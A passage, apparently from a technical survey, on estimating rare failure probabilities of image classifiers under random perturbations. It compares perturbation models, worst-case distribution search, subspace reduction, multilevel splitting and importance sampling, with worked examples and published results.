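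Arif and colleagues also consider multiplying the separate accuracies, which would be enough if corruptions acted independently. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would then combine to 50.4%. However, multiplication counts mistakes on clean images more than once. If a model is 95% accurate and three corruptions have no effect on it, multiplication gives 86% instead of 95%. Dividing each accuracy by the clean accuracy before combining them, then multiplying the result by the clean accuracy, removes this error.

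Severe combinations of perturbations can make an image unrecognisable, in which case we can learn little about the model from a changed prediction. As a rough check, Arif and colleagues use the Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of altered images departs from the originals. On driving scenes, two combinations with the same total severity scored 0.044 and 0.088, and the researchers judged only the first likely to be valid. On CIFAR-10, however, images with the same distance could be recognisable or unrecognisable, so someone still has to inspect them.

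### Transformations with a few parameters

A rotation has one parameter, the angle, and a colour shift has perhaps three. For these perturbations, the assessor needs only the distribution of the parameters. For example, measuring the angles of a few hundred installed cameras would show how much a typical camera tilts.

With so few dimensions, the assessor can check every region of the parameter space. Suppose camera tilt is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The assessor rotates a photograph in steps of 0.1 degrees and finds that the prediction changes only beyond 7 degrees in either direction. Then P = 2Φ(−3.5), or about 0.05%. The scan takes a few hundred model runs, whereas plain sampling would need about 200,000 to measure this P to within 10%.

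The range of the distribution should be chosen as carefully as its shape. In their driving tests, Arif and colleagues shift images by 20 to 100 pixels and enlarge them up to six times. These levels are deliberately severe, so a uniform distribution over them would greatly overstate the failure probability for a camera that moves by a pixel or two.

### Learned generative models

A generative model turns a short list of random numbers, known as a *latent vector*, into an image or another kind of input. In principle it can learn disturbances that nobody knows how to write down, such as dirt on a lens. It needs more data than any of the other options. The data must include many disturbed inputs, preferably paired with undisturbed versions of the same scenes so that the model can separate the disturbance from the content.

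To estimate P, the model must produce realistic samples and generate each disturbance at the right frequency. A training set of 10,000 examples contains, on average, one instance of a disturbance that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The data therefore provide the least information about the disturbances that are most important for rare failures. Arif and colleagues add that existing tests that vary latent vectors do not guarantee that the resulting change corresponds to a meaningful disturbance.

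| Choice | Data needed | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian formula | repeated measurements of the same object | wrong σ or missing correlations |
| Transition matrix | counts of recording errors and of each value | wrong direction of conditioning |
| Simulator | field records for its inputs | errors in the simulator itself |
| Corruption suite | frequency of each corruption and severity | treating severity levels as equally likely |
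| Parametric transformation | distribution of a few parameters | a range wider than occurs in use |
| Generative model | many disturbed examples, preferably in pairs | wrong frequencies, above all for rare disturbances |

Whichever option the assessor picks, it needs a test against disturbances recorded in the field.

### Searching for the worst allowed distribution

Often the assessor has no data on the disturbances beyond a limit on their size. Wang and colleagues propose *non-parametric probabilistic robustness* for this situation. They do not assume one perturbation distribution but define a set A of allowed ones, and take the robustness under whichever member of A causes the most failures. For an input x with true label y,

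R(x, y) = min over ω in A of Pr[ f(x + ε) = y ], where ε is drawn from ω.

Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since A may have no worst member. Every distribution in A keeps the disturbance within a fixed size limit. In the experiments, no pixel may change by more than a radius γ.

Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution with a *Gaussian mixture*, which draws each disturbance from one of K Gaussians chosen at random. The search works as follows:

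1. Take a batch of training images that the classifier gets right. The classifier itself stays fixed throughout.
2. Feed the classifier's internal features for each image, its label, or both into a small neural network. The network returns the K mixture weights, means and covariance matrices. In the simplest version, all images share one mixture.
3. Draw 32 disturbances per image from the mixture. They have only 128 or 256 dimensions, because a full covariance matrix for every pixel would be too large.
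4. Enlarge each disturbance to the size of the image with bicubic interpolation, which fills in pixels smoothly from their neighbours. Then pass each value through γ·tanh, so that no pixel changes by more than γ.
5. Run the classifier on the disturbed images and measure by how much the true class still leads the runner-up.
6. Adjust the small network to reduce that lead, and repeat for 50 passes through the training images.
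7. Fix the mixture, draw new disturbances for the test images that the classifier gets right, and count the share that keep their label.

The last step is plain sampling. Step 6 requires gradients, but a random choice among K Gaussians has none, so during training Wang and colleagues replace each choice with a weighted blend of all K. The blend gradually approaches a single choice. The method also needs gradients through the classifier, so it does not work on a model that the assessor can only query.

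Wang and colleagues write that the method learns the distribution "directly from data", but these data are labelled images and include no recordings of noise. The only information the calculation uses about the disturbances is the limit on their size.

### How far the estimates differ

For the same size limit, the three kinds of robustness have a fixed order:

adversarial ≤ non-parametric ≤ probabilistic.

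The first inequality extends the earlier result that adversarial robustness can never exceed probabilistic robustness, because that result holds for every distribution in A, including the worst. The second holds because the distribution behind an ordinary probabilistic estimate is in A, so the minimum over A cannot be higher than that estimate.

Wang and colleagues measured all three on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The limit was γ = 16/255, about 6% of the full brightness range. The robustness figures below are for ResNet-18, and the last column covers all four networks they tested:

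| Dataset | Strongest attack | Non-parametric | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Gap between uniform and non-parametric, four networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00% | 76.29% | 95.28% | 97.21% | 8 to 21 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02% | 58.65% | 86.51% | 91.48% | 28 to 33 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.00% | 53.20% | 92.26% | 95.17% | 31 to 42 points |

On CIFAR-10, the learned distribution caused failures on 24% of draws, compared with 3% for uniform noise. The gap shrinks as the limit γ decreases. At γ = 4/255, ResNet-18's non-parametric robustness was 96.77% and its robustness to uniform noise was 99.71%.

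The choice of distribution can also change which model looks most robust. Under uniform noise on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 was the most robust of the four networks and the larger ResNet-50 came third. Under the learned distributions, ResNet-50 came first with 86.84% and ResNet-18 came third.

Most of the extra computing time comes from fitting the mixture. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each pass took 69 seconds on one graphics card, or nearly an hour for 50 passes. Evaluating the test set afterwards took 4 seconds, compared with 2.6 for Gaussian noise. Fitting took about 14 hours for the slowest network on Tiny ImageNet.

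### The set determines the answer

If A contains every distribution within the size limit, the worst distribution is simply an attack, because A then includes distributions that put all their probability on a single disturbance. The worst of these puts it on a disturbance that makes the model fail. Wang and colleagues prove that the non-parametric robustness therefore equals the adversarial robustness. The measured 76.29% is far above zero only because the search was restricted.

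Some of these restrictions have little to do with real noise. When Wang and colleagues removed the enlargement step and let the mixture set every pixel directly, the robustness of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 76.27% to 51.76%. They left this version out of the main experiments because it was unstable and computationally demanding. Across all the versions they tried, the same network's robustness at the same radius ranged from 36.92% to 85.36%.

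The search also fails to find the worst distribution among those it allows. A mixture that adapts to each image should do at least as much damage as one shared by all images, because the shared mixture is a special case of the adaptive one. With seven Gaussians, however, the shared mixture reduced robustness to 73.25%, while the one that adapted to image features reduced it only to 84.17%. In a smaller test with one Gaussian, robustness was 0.50 after 100 passes, 0.39 after 300 and 0.34 after 500, and it was still falling when the test ended.

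An imperfect search overestimates the minimum, so the result is not a guaranteed lower limit on robustness. It also doesn't cover disturbances outside the set. Mild motion blur left ResNet-50 with 76% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the non-parametric estimate of 87%. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 42% and 64%. This does not contradict the proved ordering, since blur can change pixels near an edge by more than γ. But an engineer who took 87% as a cautious estimate for a moving camera would have overestimated the model's robustness.

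The approach is more convincing when A is based on something the assessor knows. In the flat-boundary case with δ/σ = 3 and 3,072 dimensions, independent noise gives P = 0.13%. If A contains every Gaussian with the same total variance, the worst one puts all of it along w, so the standard deviation in that direction is σ√3072 and P rises to 48%. If sensor tests show that the variance in any one direction is at most 2σ², the worst-case P is Φ(−3/√2), or 1.7%. This is still thirteen times the original estimate, but the assessor can defend it with measurements.

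### Keeping only the principal components

Many methods for rare failures work better in fewer dimensions, so assessors often try to describe the disturbances with fewer numbers. Scher and Trügler suggest *principal component analysis*, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. The assessor disturbs the input only along the leading directions. They add that this will not work for every application. For example, white noise, which is independent and equally strong in every pixel, does not appear in the leading components.

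Part of the problem is that the components are usually computed from the inputs, not the noise. The leading components of photographs are broad patterns of light and dark, whereas white noise spreads evenly over all directions, so the first 100 of 3,072 components would contain only about 3% of its variance. Computing the components from the noise would not help, because they would all have the same variance, leaving no reason to prefer any of them.

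The flat-boundary case shows how large the error can be. Let c be the length of the part of w that lies inside the chosen subspace. Since w has length 1, c is between 0 and 1. If the assessor keeps only the part of the noise inside the subspace, its component along w has standard deviation cσ instead of σ. The estimate becomes

P_sub = Φ(−δ/(cσ)).

With δ/σ = 3 and c = 0.6, the nearest failure within the subspace is 5σ away instead of 3σ. The estimate drops from Φ(−3) = 1.3 × 10⁻³ to Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 4,700 times too low. Other values of c give:

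| Part of w inside the subspace (c) | Estimate when the true P is 1.3 × 10⁻³ | Factor by which it is too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 |
| 0.6 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,700 |
| 0.3 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 10²⁰ |

A random subspace does even worse. The √(d/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues gives a c of only about 0.1 when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions.

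Correlated noise has a few strong components, which makes the method more promising, but the share of variance kept does not reliably predict the error. If λ_i is the variance of the noise along component v_i, the variance along w is Σ λ_i (w·v_i)². A weak component can therefore matter as much as a strong one if the model is sensitive to it. Suppose a brightness drift has standard deviation 10 and w·v_i = 0.1, while a fine stripe pattern has standard deviation 1 and lies almost exactly along w. The two contribute almost equally to the variance along w. Keeping only the drift retains 99% of the noise variance, but gives an estimate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ when the true P is 1.3 × 10⁻³.

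Structural engineers have measured this kind of error on simulated parts. Tvagi and Fuhg (2025), in *Deep Inverse Rosenblatt Transport for Structural Reliability Analysis*, describe materials whose stiffness varies from place to place with a Karhunen–Loève expansion, the equivalent of principal components for a random field. For a steel plate with a hole, the estimated failure probability depended strongly on the number of components:

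| Components kept | Transport method | Subset simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 250 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns come from different estimators, and both rise by a factor of several hundred. Part of the rise may come from the simulated strain measurements, which also affect the probabilities and may have differed between runs. For a beam with a load at its end, however, the estimates with 5, 10 and 20 components were 4.10, 4.13 and 4.11 × 10⁻⁶. This is probably because the beam fails when its tip bends too far, which depends on stiffness averaged along its length, while the plate fails at whichever point has the highest stress, so fine local detail matters. An image classifier could behave like either, so the assessor should keep adding components until the estimate stops changing.

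### Latent spaces and transformation parameters

Disturbing the latent vector of a generative model also reduces the dimension, from thousands of pixels to perhaps a hundred numbers. Like principal components, this method leaves out some disturbances, because the model cannot produce any outside its range. A model trained on clean photographs, for example, would not have learned to generate sensor noise. The model may also fail to reproduce the original photograph exactly, in which case the assessor is testing the classifier near a slightly different input. The enlargement step of Wang and colleagues is a simple example of restricting disturbances to a smooth low-dimensional space, and the 25-point drop when they removed it shows that such a space can leave out many harmful disturbances.

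Transformation parameters introduce no error of this kind when the disturbance is a rotation or a colour shift. If the camera also has sensor noise, the assessor has to add a random draw of that noise to each rotated image, because a scan over angles alone would miss failures that rotation and noise cause together.

### Directions found from failures

A better way to choose a subspace is to look for directions that affect failure. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) does this with gradients of the margin function, which engineers call the limit-state function. The method averages the products of gradient components over samples that move closer to failure step by step, and keeps the directions in which the gradients are large. Near a flat boundary, every gradient points along w, so the method finds one direction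 however many pixels the image has, and c equals 1.

When the boundary is curved, the gradients point in different directions and the subspace needs more dimensions. The 2020 paper reports that for highly nonlinear problems, the number of directions increased in the last steps, as the samples reached the failure region. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) looks for the subspace using large deviation theory, which studies the most likely way for a rare event to happen. The paper attributes the low-dimensional structure of many such problems to correlations among the random inputs and to a response that depends on only a few combinations of them.

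Both papers use the subspace to decide where to sample, not to remove noise from the problem. Keeping the noise that lies outside the subspace matters more than which subspace is chosen. In the example with c = 0.6, the noise inside the subspace contributes 0.36σ² to the variance along w and the noise outside contributes 0.64σ². If the assessor pushes samples towards failure within the subspace but still draws the remaining noise at random, the two parts add up to σ² and the correct P is still 1.3 × 10⁻³. A poor subspace then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

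These methods need gradients, which a model behind a query interface does not provide. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* finds influential directions from function values alone, and compares many competing techniques on a set of test problems. Both kinds of method first need samples that reach the failures. If a classifier can fail in two separate regions and the samples reach only one, the subspace may leave out the direction that leads to the other.

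An assessor who wants to discard part of the noise can test the effect with relatively few model runs by making the noise stronger. Increasing σ by half lowers δ/σ from 3 to 2. The full noise then causes about 228 failures in 10,000 draws, while noise restricted to a subspace with c = 0.6 causes about four in another 10,000. These 20,000 model runs are enough to show that the subspace has lost important directions. Agreement at the higher noise level is less conclusive, because the error grows as failures become rarer. With c = 0.9, the estimate is 3 times too low at δ/σ = 3 but 21 times too low at δ/σ = 5.

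## Sampling aimed at rare failures

When failures are rare, almost every model run in plain sampling tests a harmless perturbation. For the ImageNet photograph at distance 5σ from a flat boundary, where P is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, plain sampling finds about one failure in every 3.5 million draws. Two families of methods direct more runs towards the failures and still estimate P under the original perturbation distribution. *Multilevel splitting* approaches the failures in stages, while *importance sampling* draws from another distribution and reweights the results.

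### Multilevel splitting

A disturbance that raises the margin function s to −0.5 has come closer to causing a failure than one that leaves it at −4. Plain sampling ignores this information, but splitting uses it. Take a rising series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. A disturbance that reaches one level has also passed all the lower ones, so

P = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

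If the levels are close enough together, each factor is around 0.1, which a few thousand samples can measure well. Ordinary draws supply only the first factor. The others require samples from the perturbation distribution restricted to disturbances above the previous level, which splitting produces by copying and moving the samples it already has. *Adaptive* multilevel splitting also chooses the levels as it goes:

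1. Draw N disturbances from the perturbation distribution, compute s for each, and start the estimate at 1.
2. Rank the samples by s. Set the level L to the value that the top fraction ρ of them reach, or to 0 if that value is positive.
3. Multiply the estimate by the share of samples with s ≥ L.
4. If the estimate is now below a chosen floor, stop and return 0. If L = 0, stop and return the estimate.
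5. Discard the samples below L and copy survivors at random until there are N again.
6. Move every sample by M steps of a Markov chain that keeps it at or above L, then return to step 2.

Webb and colleagues added the floor when they applied the algorithm to neural networks, because without it the algorithm would run forever on a model that never fails.

The chain in step 6 uses the *Metropolis–Hastings* rule. Each iteration proposes a small random change to the disturbance and rejects it if s would fall below L. Otherwise, it accepts the change with probability p(new)/p(old), or always if the new disturbance is more likely. After a rejection, the sample stays unchanged. Given enough iterations, the copies drift apart and behave like fresh draws from the restricted distribution. The survivors at the last level are actual failures, which an engineer can inspect.

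The names for these methods overlap. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which studies communication networks, distinguishes fixed-level splitting, where the analyst sets the levels in advance, from adaptive splitting and from *subset simulation*, which uses Markov chains to estimate each stage. The algorithm above fits the descriptions of both adaptive splitting and subset simulation. In *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (2026), "multilevel" instead refers to increasingly accurate approximations of the model.

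### The cost of one estimate

Suppose we apply splitting to the photograph example, where σ = 0.1 and the boundary is at distance 0.5, with ρ = 0.1 and N = 10,000. If everything goes well, the levels correspond to distances of about 0.128, 0.233, 0.309, 0.372, 0.426 and 0.475 toward the boundary. Each of the six levels multiplies the estimate by 0.1. About 29% of the final set lies beyond 0.5, so the estimate is 0.29 × 10⁻⁶.

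If the samples at every level were independent, each factor P_k would have a squared relative error of (1 − P_k)/(N·P_k). This is 9/N for each of the six full levels and about 2.5/N for the last factor. The squared errors add up to 56.5/N, which gives a relative error of 7.5%. Samples from real chains are correlated, so the actual error is larger.

The algorithm starts with 10,000 draws, and every chain step also requires a model run to compute s. At 1,000 steps per move, the six moves take 10,000 × 1,000 × 6 = 6 × 10⁷ runs. Plain sampling needs about 6 × 10⁸ runs for the same error, ten times as many. At the ResNet-50 speed used earlier, splitting takes 18 hours and plain sampling takes eight days.

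The advantage depends strongly on P:

| P | Idealised relative error | Runs for splitting | Runs for plain sampling | Plain ÷ splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6.0% | 3 × 10⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁶ | 0.09 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 6.7% | 4 × 10⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁷ | 0.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7.3% | 5 × 10⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 4 |
| 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5% | 6 × 10⁷ | 6 × 10⁸ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9.0% | 8 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 1,500 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10.4% | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10¹³ | 840,000 |

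When failures are ten times rarer, splitting needs only 10⁷ more runs, but plain sampling needs almost ten times as many. Plain sampling needs fewer runs than splitting when the failure probability is above about 10⁻⁵. If 100 chain steps per move were enough, splitting would need a tenth as many runs, and the two methods would need the same number at a failure probability near 10⁻⁴.

A larger ρ gives a smaller idealised error. With ρ = 0.5, the error would be 4.7%, but the samples would have to move 21 times instead of six. In practice, Webb and colleagues found that a high ρ biased the estimates and that longer chains reduced the bias. They settled on ρ = 0.1.

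### The first tests on networks

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a network small enough for formal verification, which takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Verification had shown that the network can violate 172 of the dataset's 500 properties but not the other 328. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, splitting found violations of all 172 and returned an estimate of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed 8 of the 172. The two methods agreed closely when violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

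A splitting run typically took 3 seconds and a plain run took 3 minutes. This comparison overstates splitting's advantage on the common violations, because plain sampling could have measured those with far fewer than 10¹⁰ draws. The eight missed properties are better evidence for splitting.

The next tests used uniform noise on image networks. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, 250 chain steps gave acceptably accurate estimates on MNIST, and 1,000 gave highly accurate ones. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many values, needed longer chains for comparable accuracy. Webb and colleagues tried up to 2,000 steps. Splitting took a few minutes per estimate, compared with about twenty minutes for 5 × 10⁹ plain draws.

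They also tested a DenseNet with about two million parameters on CIFAR-100, setting N to 300 because no more samples fitted in memory at once. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes, and its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling where both were feasible. But with so few samples, even the idealised relative error after six levels is 42%, so the estimates are better for finding the order of magnitude of P than for comparing two similar models.

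In a further experiment, they tracked P for 50 MNIST images while training a network to resist perturbations of radius up to 0.1. Robustness at radius 0.2 improved, but at radius 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. The floor here was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Plain sampling could not confirm an estimate near that floor, so the estimate's accuracy depends entirely on how well the chains moved.

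### Replacing one sample at a time

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a variant called the *last-particle* algorithm. At each iteration it discards only the sample with the lowest s, copies one of the others and moves the copy by t chain steps. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. If the chains work perfectly, the number of replacements before all the samples are failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean N·ln(1/P).

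The assessor can use this known distribution to test whether P is below a critical value p_c. They choose m so that, for a model with P = p_c, the algorithm has only a 1% chance of making m replacements before finishing. If the algorithm reaches m replacements, the model passes. With N = 2 and p_c = 10⁻¹⁰, m is 64. At 40 chain steps per replacement, a pass takes about 2,600 model runs, whereas plain sampling would need 4.6 × 10¹⁰ draws without a failure for the same 99% confidence.

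As with plain sampling, a model needs a P far below the limit to pass reliably. In this example, even a model with P near 10⁻¹⁴ passes only about half the time. With two samples, the algorithm also gives a very poor estimate of P. When P is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, it makes 30 replacements on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Each replacement halves the estimate, so one standard deviation changes the estimate by a factor of about 45.

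Tit and colleagues write that their method needs four orders of magnitude fewer runs than that of Webb and colleagues. They compare one iteration with 2 samples and 50 chain steps to one with 1,000 samples and 1,000 steps, so most of the reduction comes from accepting less precision and using shorter chains. For a relative error of 7.5% in the photograph example, the last-particle algorithm needs about 2,700 samples and 40,000 replacements. At 1,000 steps per replacement, that takes 4 × 10⁷ runs, only a third fewer than adaptive splitting. The replacements must also be made one after another, which leaves a graphics card underused unless the assessor tests several inputs at once.

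The chain moves are a more general improvement. For Gaussian noise, the algorithm proposes

new = (old + h·g)/√(1 + h²),

where g is a fresh draw of the noise and h sets the size of the step. The new disturbance has variance (σ² + h²σ²)/(1 + h²) = σ², so the move preserves the Gaussian distribution and only the level can cause a rejection. Without the division, the step would usually make the disturbance too long. At h = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, Metropolis–Hastings would then accept only about one step in 180, even with no level to respect. The method handles uniform noise by sampling Gaussian variables and transforming them.

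On 225 verification problems for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the test at p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰ passed all 107 cases that a formal verifier had certified. It also passed nine that the verifier had found unsafe, with the same result in ten repeated runs. Tit and colleagues attribute this to p_c being too high, which would mean that the failures have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. The test would also pass these cases if its chains could not reach the failures.

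On ImageNet, with p_c = 10⁻¹⁵ and uniform noise of radius 0.02, the test passed ResNet-50 on 81 of 100 photographs, using about 1,500 runs and 34 seconds per photograph. The chains had only 20 steps per replacement in 150,528 dimensions, and there was no reference estimate to check the results against. Later work by the same researchers gives reason to doubt that such short chains are enough.

### Moving the samples with gradients

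A random step in thousands of dimensions seldom makes much progress towards failure. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use the network's gradient to choose better steps. A sharp cut-off at a level has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth penalty. Let V(x) = max(−s(x), 0), which is zero for a failure and grows with the distance in score from failing. At each stage the samples follow the density

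p(x)·e^(−βV(x)), up to a constant.

At β = 0 this is the original perturbation distribution. As β grows, the density concentrates on failures. The algorithm moves from β to a larger β′ as follows:

1. Choose β′ so that the weights e^(−(β′−β)V) leave an *effective sample size* equal to a set share of N. This size is (Σ weights)²/Σ weights², and it equals N if all the weights are the same.
2. Multiply the estimate of P by the average weight.
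3. Discard samples with probability that rises with V and replace them with copies of survivors.
4. Move each sample with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats it like a ball rolling on a surface whose slope comes from the gradient.

When enough samples have reached failure, the algorithm multiplies the estimate by the share that fail and stops.

On a flat boundary, where the true P is known, the gradient methods were only slightly better at P = 10⁻⁶, and the difference disappeared with more model runs. At 10⁻¹² they were clearly better, even though Tit and colleagues counted each gradient as two runs.

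The MNIST results are more worrying for ordinary splitting. With short chains, Webb and colleagues' implementation gave estimates far below the reference, and the estimates rose steadily with chain length. At noise radius 0.15, it needed at least 500 moves per level to match the reference, while the gradient method needed 10. Short chains that used the Gaussian-preserving move without gradients also gave low estimates. The reference came from a very large run of the gradient method, so it isn't independent of that method, but the other methods converged to the same value when run long enough.

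For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, ordinary splitting estimated a failure probability of zero even with large N and long chains, while the other methods found failures. Tit and colleagues tested only one photograph on this network and one on MobileNetV2. They had to tune the effective sample size separately for each architecture, and their method cannot run on a model without gradients, such as a random forest.

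### Importance sampling and its weights

Importance sampling replaces the perturbation density p with another density q under which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral for P gives

P = ∫ L(ε) [p(ε)/q(ε)] q(ε) dε.

The assessor draws n disturbances from q, adds up the weights r = p/q of those that cause a failure, and divides the sum by n. The estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every failure that p can. Its precision depends on how much the weights vary.

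Stronger noise is a poor choice of q in high dimensions. Widening Gaussian noise by a factor a multiplies the second moment of the weights (the average of r²) by a²/√(2a² − 1) for each input dimension. For a widening of 10%, this factor is 1.0154. In four dimensions the second moment is a harmless 1.06, but in 3,072 dimensions it is 1.0154³⁰⁷², or about 2.5 × 10²⁰.

The thin shells described earlier explain this explosion. At σ = 0.1, the original noise for a CIFAR-10 image has a length near 5.54, and noise widened by 10% has a length near 6.10. Both lengths vary by less than 0.1, so the two distributions hardly overlap. A typical draw from the wider distribution has a weight of about 10⁻¹³, and the weights average 1 only because extremely rare draws have enormous weights. This is called *weight degeneracy*.

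Moving the centre of the noise works much better. Suppose q has the same σ, but its centre is at the nearest point of a flat boundary, a distance δ away in direction w. Then the weight is

r(ε) = exp( δ²/(2σ²) − δ(w·ε)/σ² ).

The value of r depends only on the component of the noise along w, because the densities in all other directions cancel. About half the draws fail, and the average of r² over all draws, counting non-failures as zero, is e^(δ²/σ²)·Φ(−2δ/σ). For δ/σ = 5, this is 6.7 times P², so about 1,000 draws are enough for a relative error of 7.5%, compared with 6 × 10⁷ runs for splitting and 6 × 10⁸ for plain sampling. The required number of draws is the same whether the input has four values or 150,528.

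Webb and colleagues ruled out the cross-entropy method, which fits q to samples step by step, because it relies on importance sampling, which they said scales poorly with dimension. This objection doesn't apply to a well-aimed shift, but it is fair when q has a separate width for every input value, because errors of just 2% in all 3,072 widths would multiply the second moment by ten or more.

Aiming q accurately can still be difficult in high dimensions. If the centre of q lies a distance o to the side of the nearest boundary point, the second moment grows by a factor of e^(o²/σ²). For example, an attack might find a boundary point that is only 11% farther away than the nearest one but 2.4σ to the side. Centring q there would raise the required number of draws from 1,000 to about 400,000. An error of 0.05σ in every one of 3,072 values would multiply the second moment by about 2,000, and the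 same error per value in 150,528 dimensions would make the estimate useless. The assessor therefore needs a search that locates the nearest failure accurately.

### Dominating points

A single shift is enough if all the failures lie beyond the plane that touches the boundary at its nearest point. Many networks also fail in other directions. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, handle this with a set of *dominating points*, each of which is the most likely failure in its own part of the input space. For independent noise of equal strength, the most likely failure is also the nearest. They find the points as follows:

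1. Find the most likely failure.
2. Draw the plane through it that touches the surface of equal noise density, and exclude everything beyond that plane.
3. Find the most likely failure in what remains, and repeat until there are none left.
4. Draw disturbances from an equal mixture of Gaussians, one centred at each point found, and weight each failure by p divided by the density of the whole mixture.

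The searches use mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method that handles yes-or-no variables. Each ReLU unit, which outputs either its input or zero, is encoded as one such variable, and random forests are formulated similarly. Because the searches are exact, they continue until they have covered every failure.

Bai and colleagues prove that for Gaussian noise and any piecewise linear model, the ratio of the estimate's second moment to P² grows at most polynomially as the failure threshold rises, while for plain sampling it grows exponentially. The theorem describes the limit as failures become rarer, so it doesn't give the number of draws needed for a particular model.

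They applied the method to classifiers of telescope images with ten input features. For one test input, a random forest of ten trees had 53 dominating points, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units had 217. With 50,000 draws per estimate, the confidence intervals were narrow for both models. Mixtures with hundreds of centres can therefore work, but even a tiny network can require that many. An exact search for dominating points is infeasible in an image network with millions of units, so an assessor would have to use a gradient search, which may miss some of them.

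### When the samples miss a failure region

Suppose an input has two flat boundaries on opposite sides, each 5σ away. The true P is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. If the assessor finds only one boundary and centres q on it, a draw reaches the other with probability Φ(−10), about 10⁻²³. After 1,000 draws, the estimate will be about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a reported error of 7.5%. More draws will reduce the reported error, but the estimate will remain about half the true P.

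The estimate is much worse if the search finds only the more distant region. With boundaries at 5σ and 6σ and the shift aimed at the 6σ boundary, the estimate is 10⁻⁹, about 290 times too low. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because a draw that reached the missing region would have a weight of around 10¹⁶ or more, but no such draw occurs in practice.

Taking some draws from p instead of q limits the weights. If 10% come from p, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents a single draw from ruining the estimate, but draws from p are no better at finding the missing region than plain sampling. A more useful approach for a ten-class classifier is to search separately for the nearest disturbance that produces each of the nine wrong classes, starting each search from several random points. These searches can still miss some failure regions, since the same wrong class can have several.

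Splitting can miss failure regions too. If the margin rises early on the way to one region and late on the way to another, splitting may discard all the samples heading for the second region at the first few levels. A larger N makes this less likely.

Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe a similar problem in an engineering method that combines subset simulation with importance sampling. That method centres its next sampling distribution on the single best sample, so it can concentrate on one failure region and miss the others. Their alternative runs several sampling distributions at once and lowers the failure threshold in stages. It uses the density of the whole mixture to weight each draw, so a draw far from the centre of its own distribution but close to another centre doesn't receive a huge weight.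 The final estimate also reuses the samples from earlier stages. On engineering benchmarks with several failure regions, the estimates had lower variance than those from competing methods.

### Learning where to sample

The ideal q is the perturbation distribution restricted to failures. Every draw from it would be a failure with a weight of exactly P, so one draw would be enough to determine P. But computing this density requires knowing P, so newer methods try to approximate the density.

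*Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) first draws samples from an approximation of the ideal density whose normalising constant is unknown. It then fits a simpler density to those samples and uses the fitted density to calculate the constant. Like splitting, it works on models that provide no gradients.

Tyagi and Fuhg instead store an approximation of the ideal density as a *tensor train*, a chain of small tables that replaces one large table. With n grid points for each of d inputs, the full table has nᵈ entries, while the chain has about d·n·r². Here r measures how strongly the inputs interact, and the saving shrinks as r grows. The method builds the density in stages, starting from one that is easy to sample. They tested it on structural problems with 2 to 250 dimensions. As motivation, they cite relative errors of 0.3 to 0.8 for an older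 method based on subset simulation in more than 20 dimensions, whereas engineers would like about 0.05.

*Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in High Dimensions* (Tyagi, de Beer and colleagues, 2026) reports low-variance estimates in up to 150 dimensions for a composite material, using a neural network as a surrogate for part of the simulation. These results are encouraging for inputs such as the ten weather variables at Graz airport, but they provide little evidence about CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 dimensions and boundaries depend on many pixels at once.

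Other work extends the same ideas to text generators. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that importance sampling did best among four methods. Text has no natural margin function, so *SCARCE* (2026) learns a score for subset simulation.

### Warning signs

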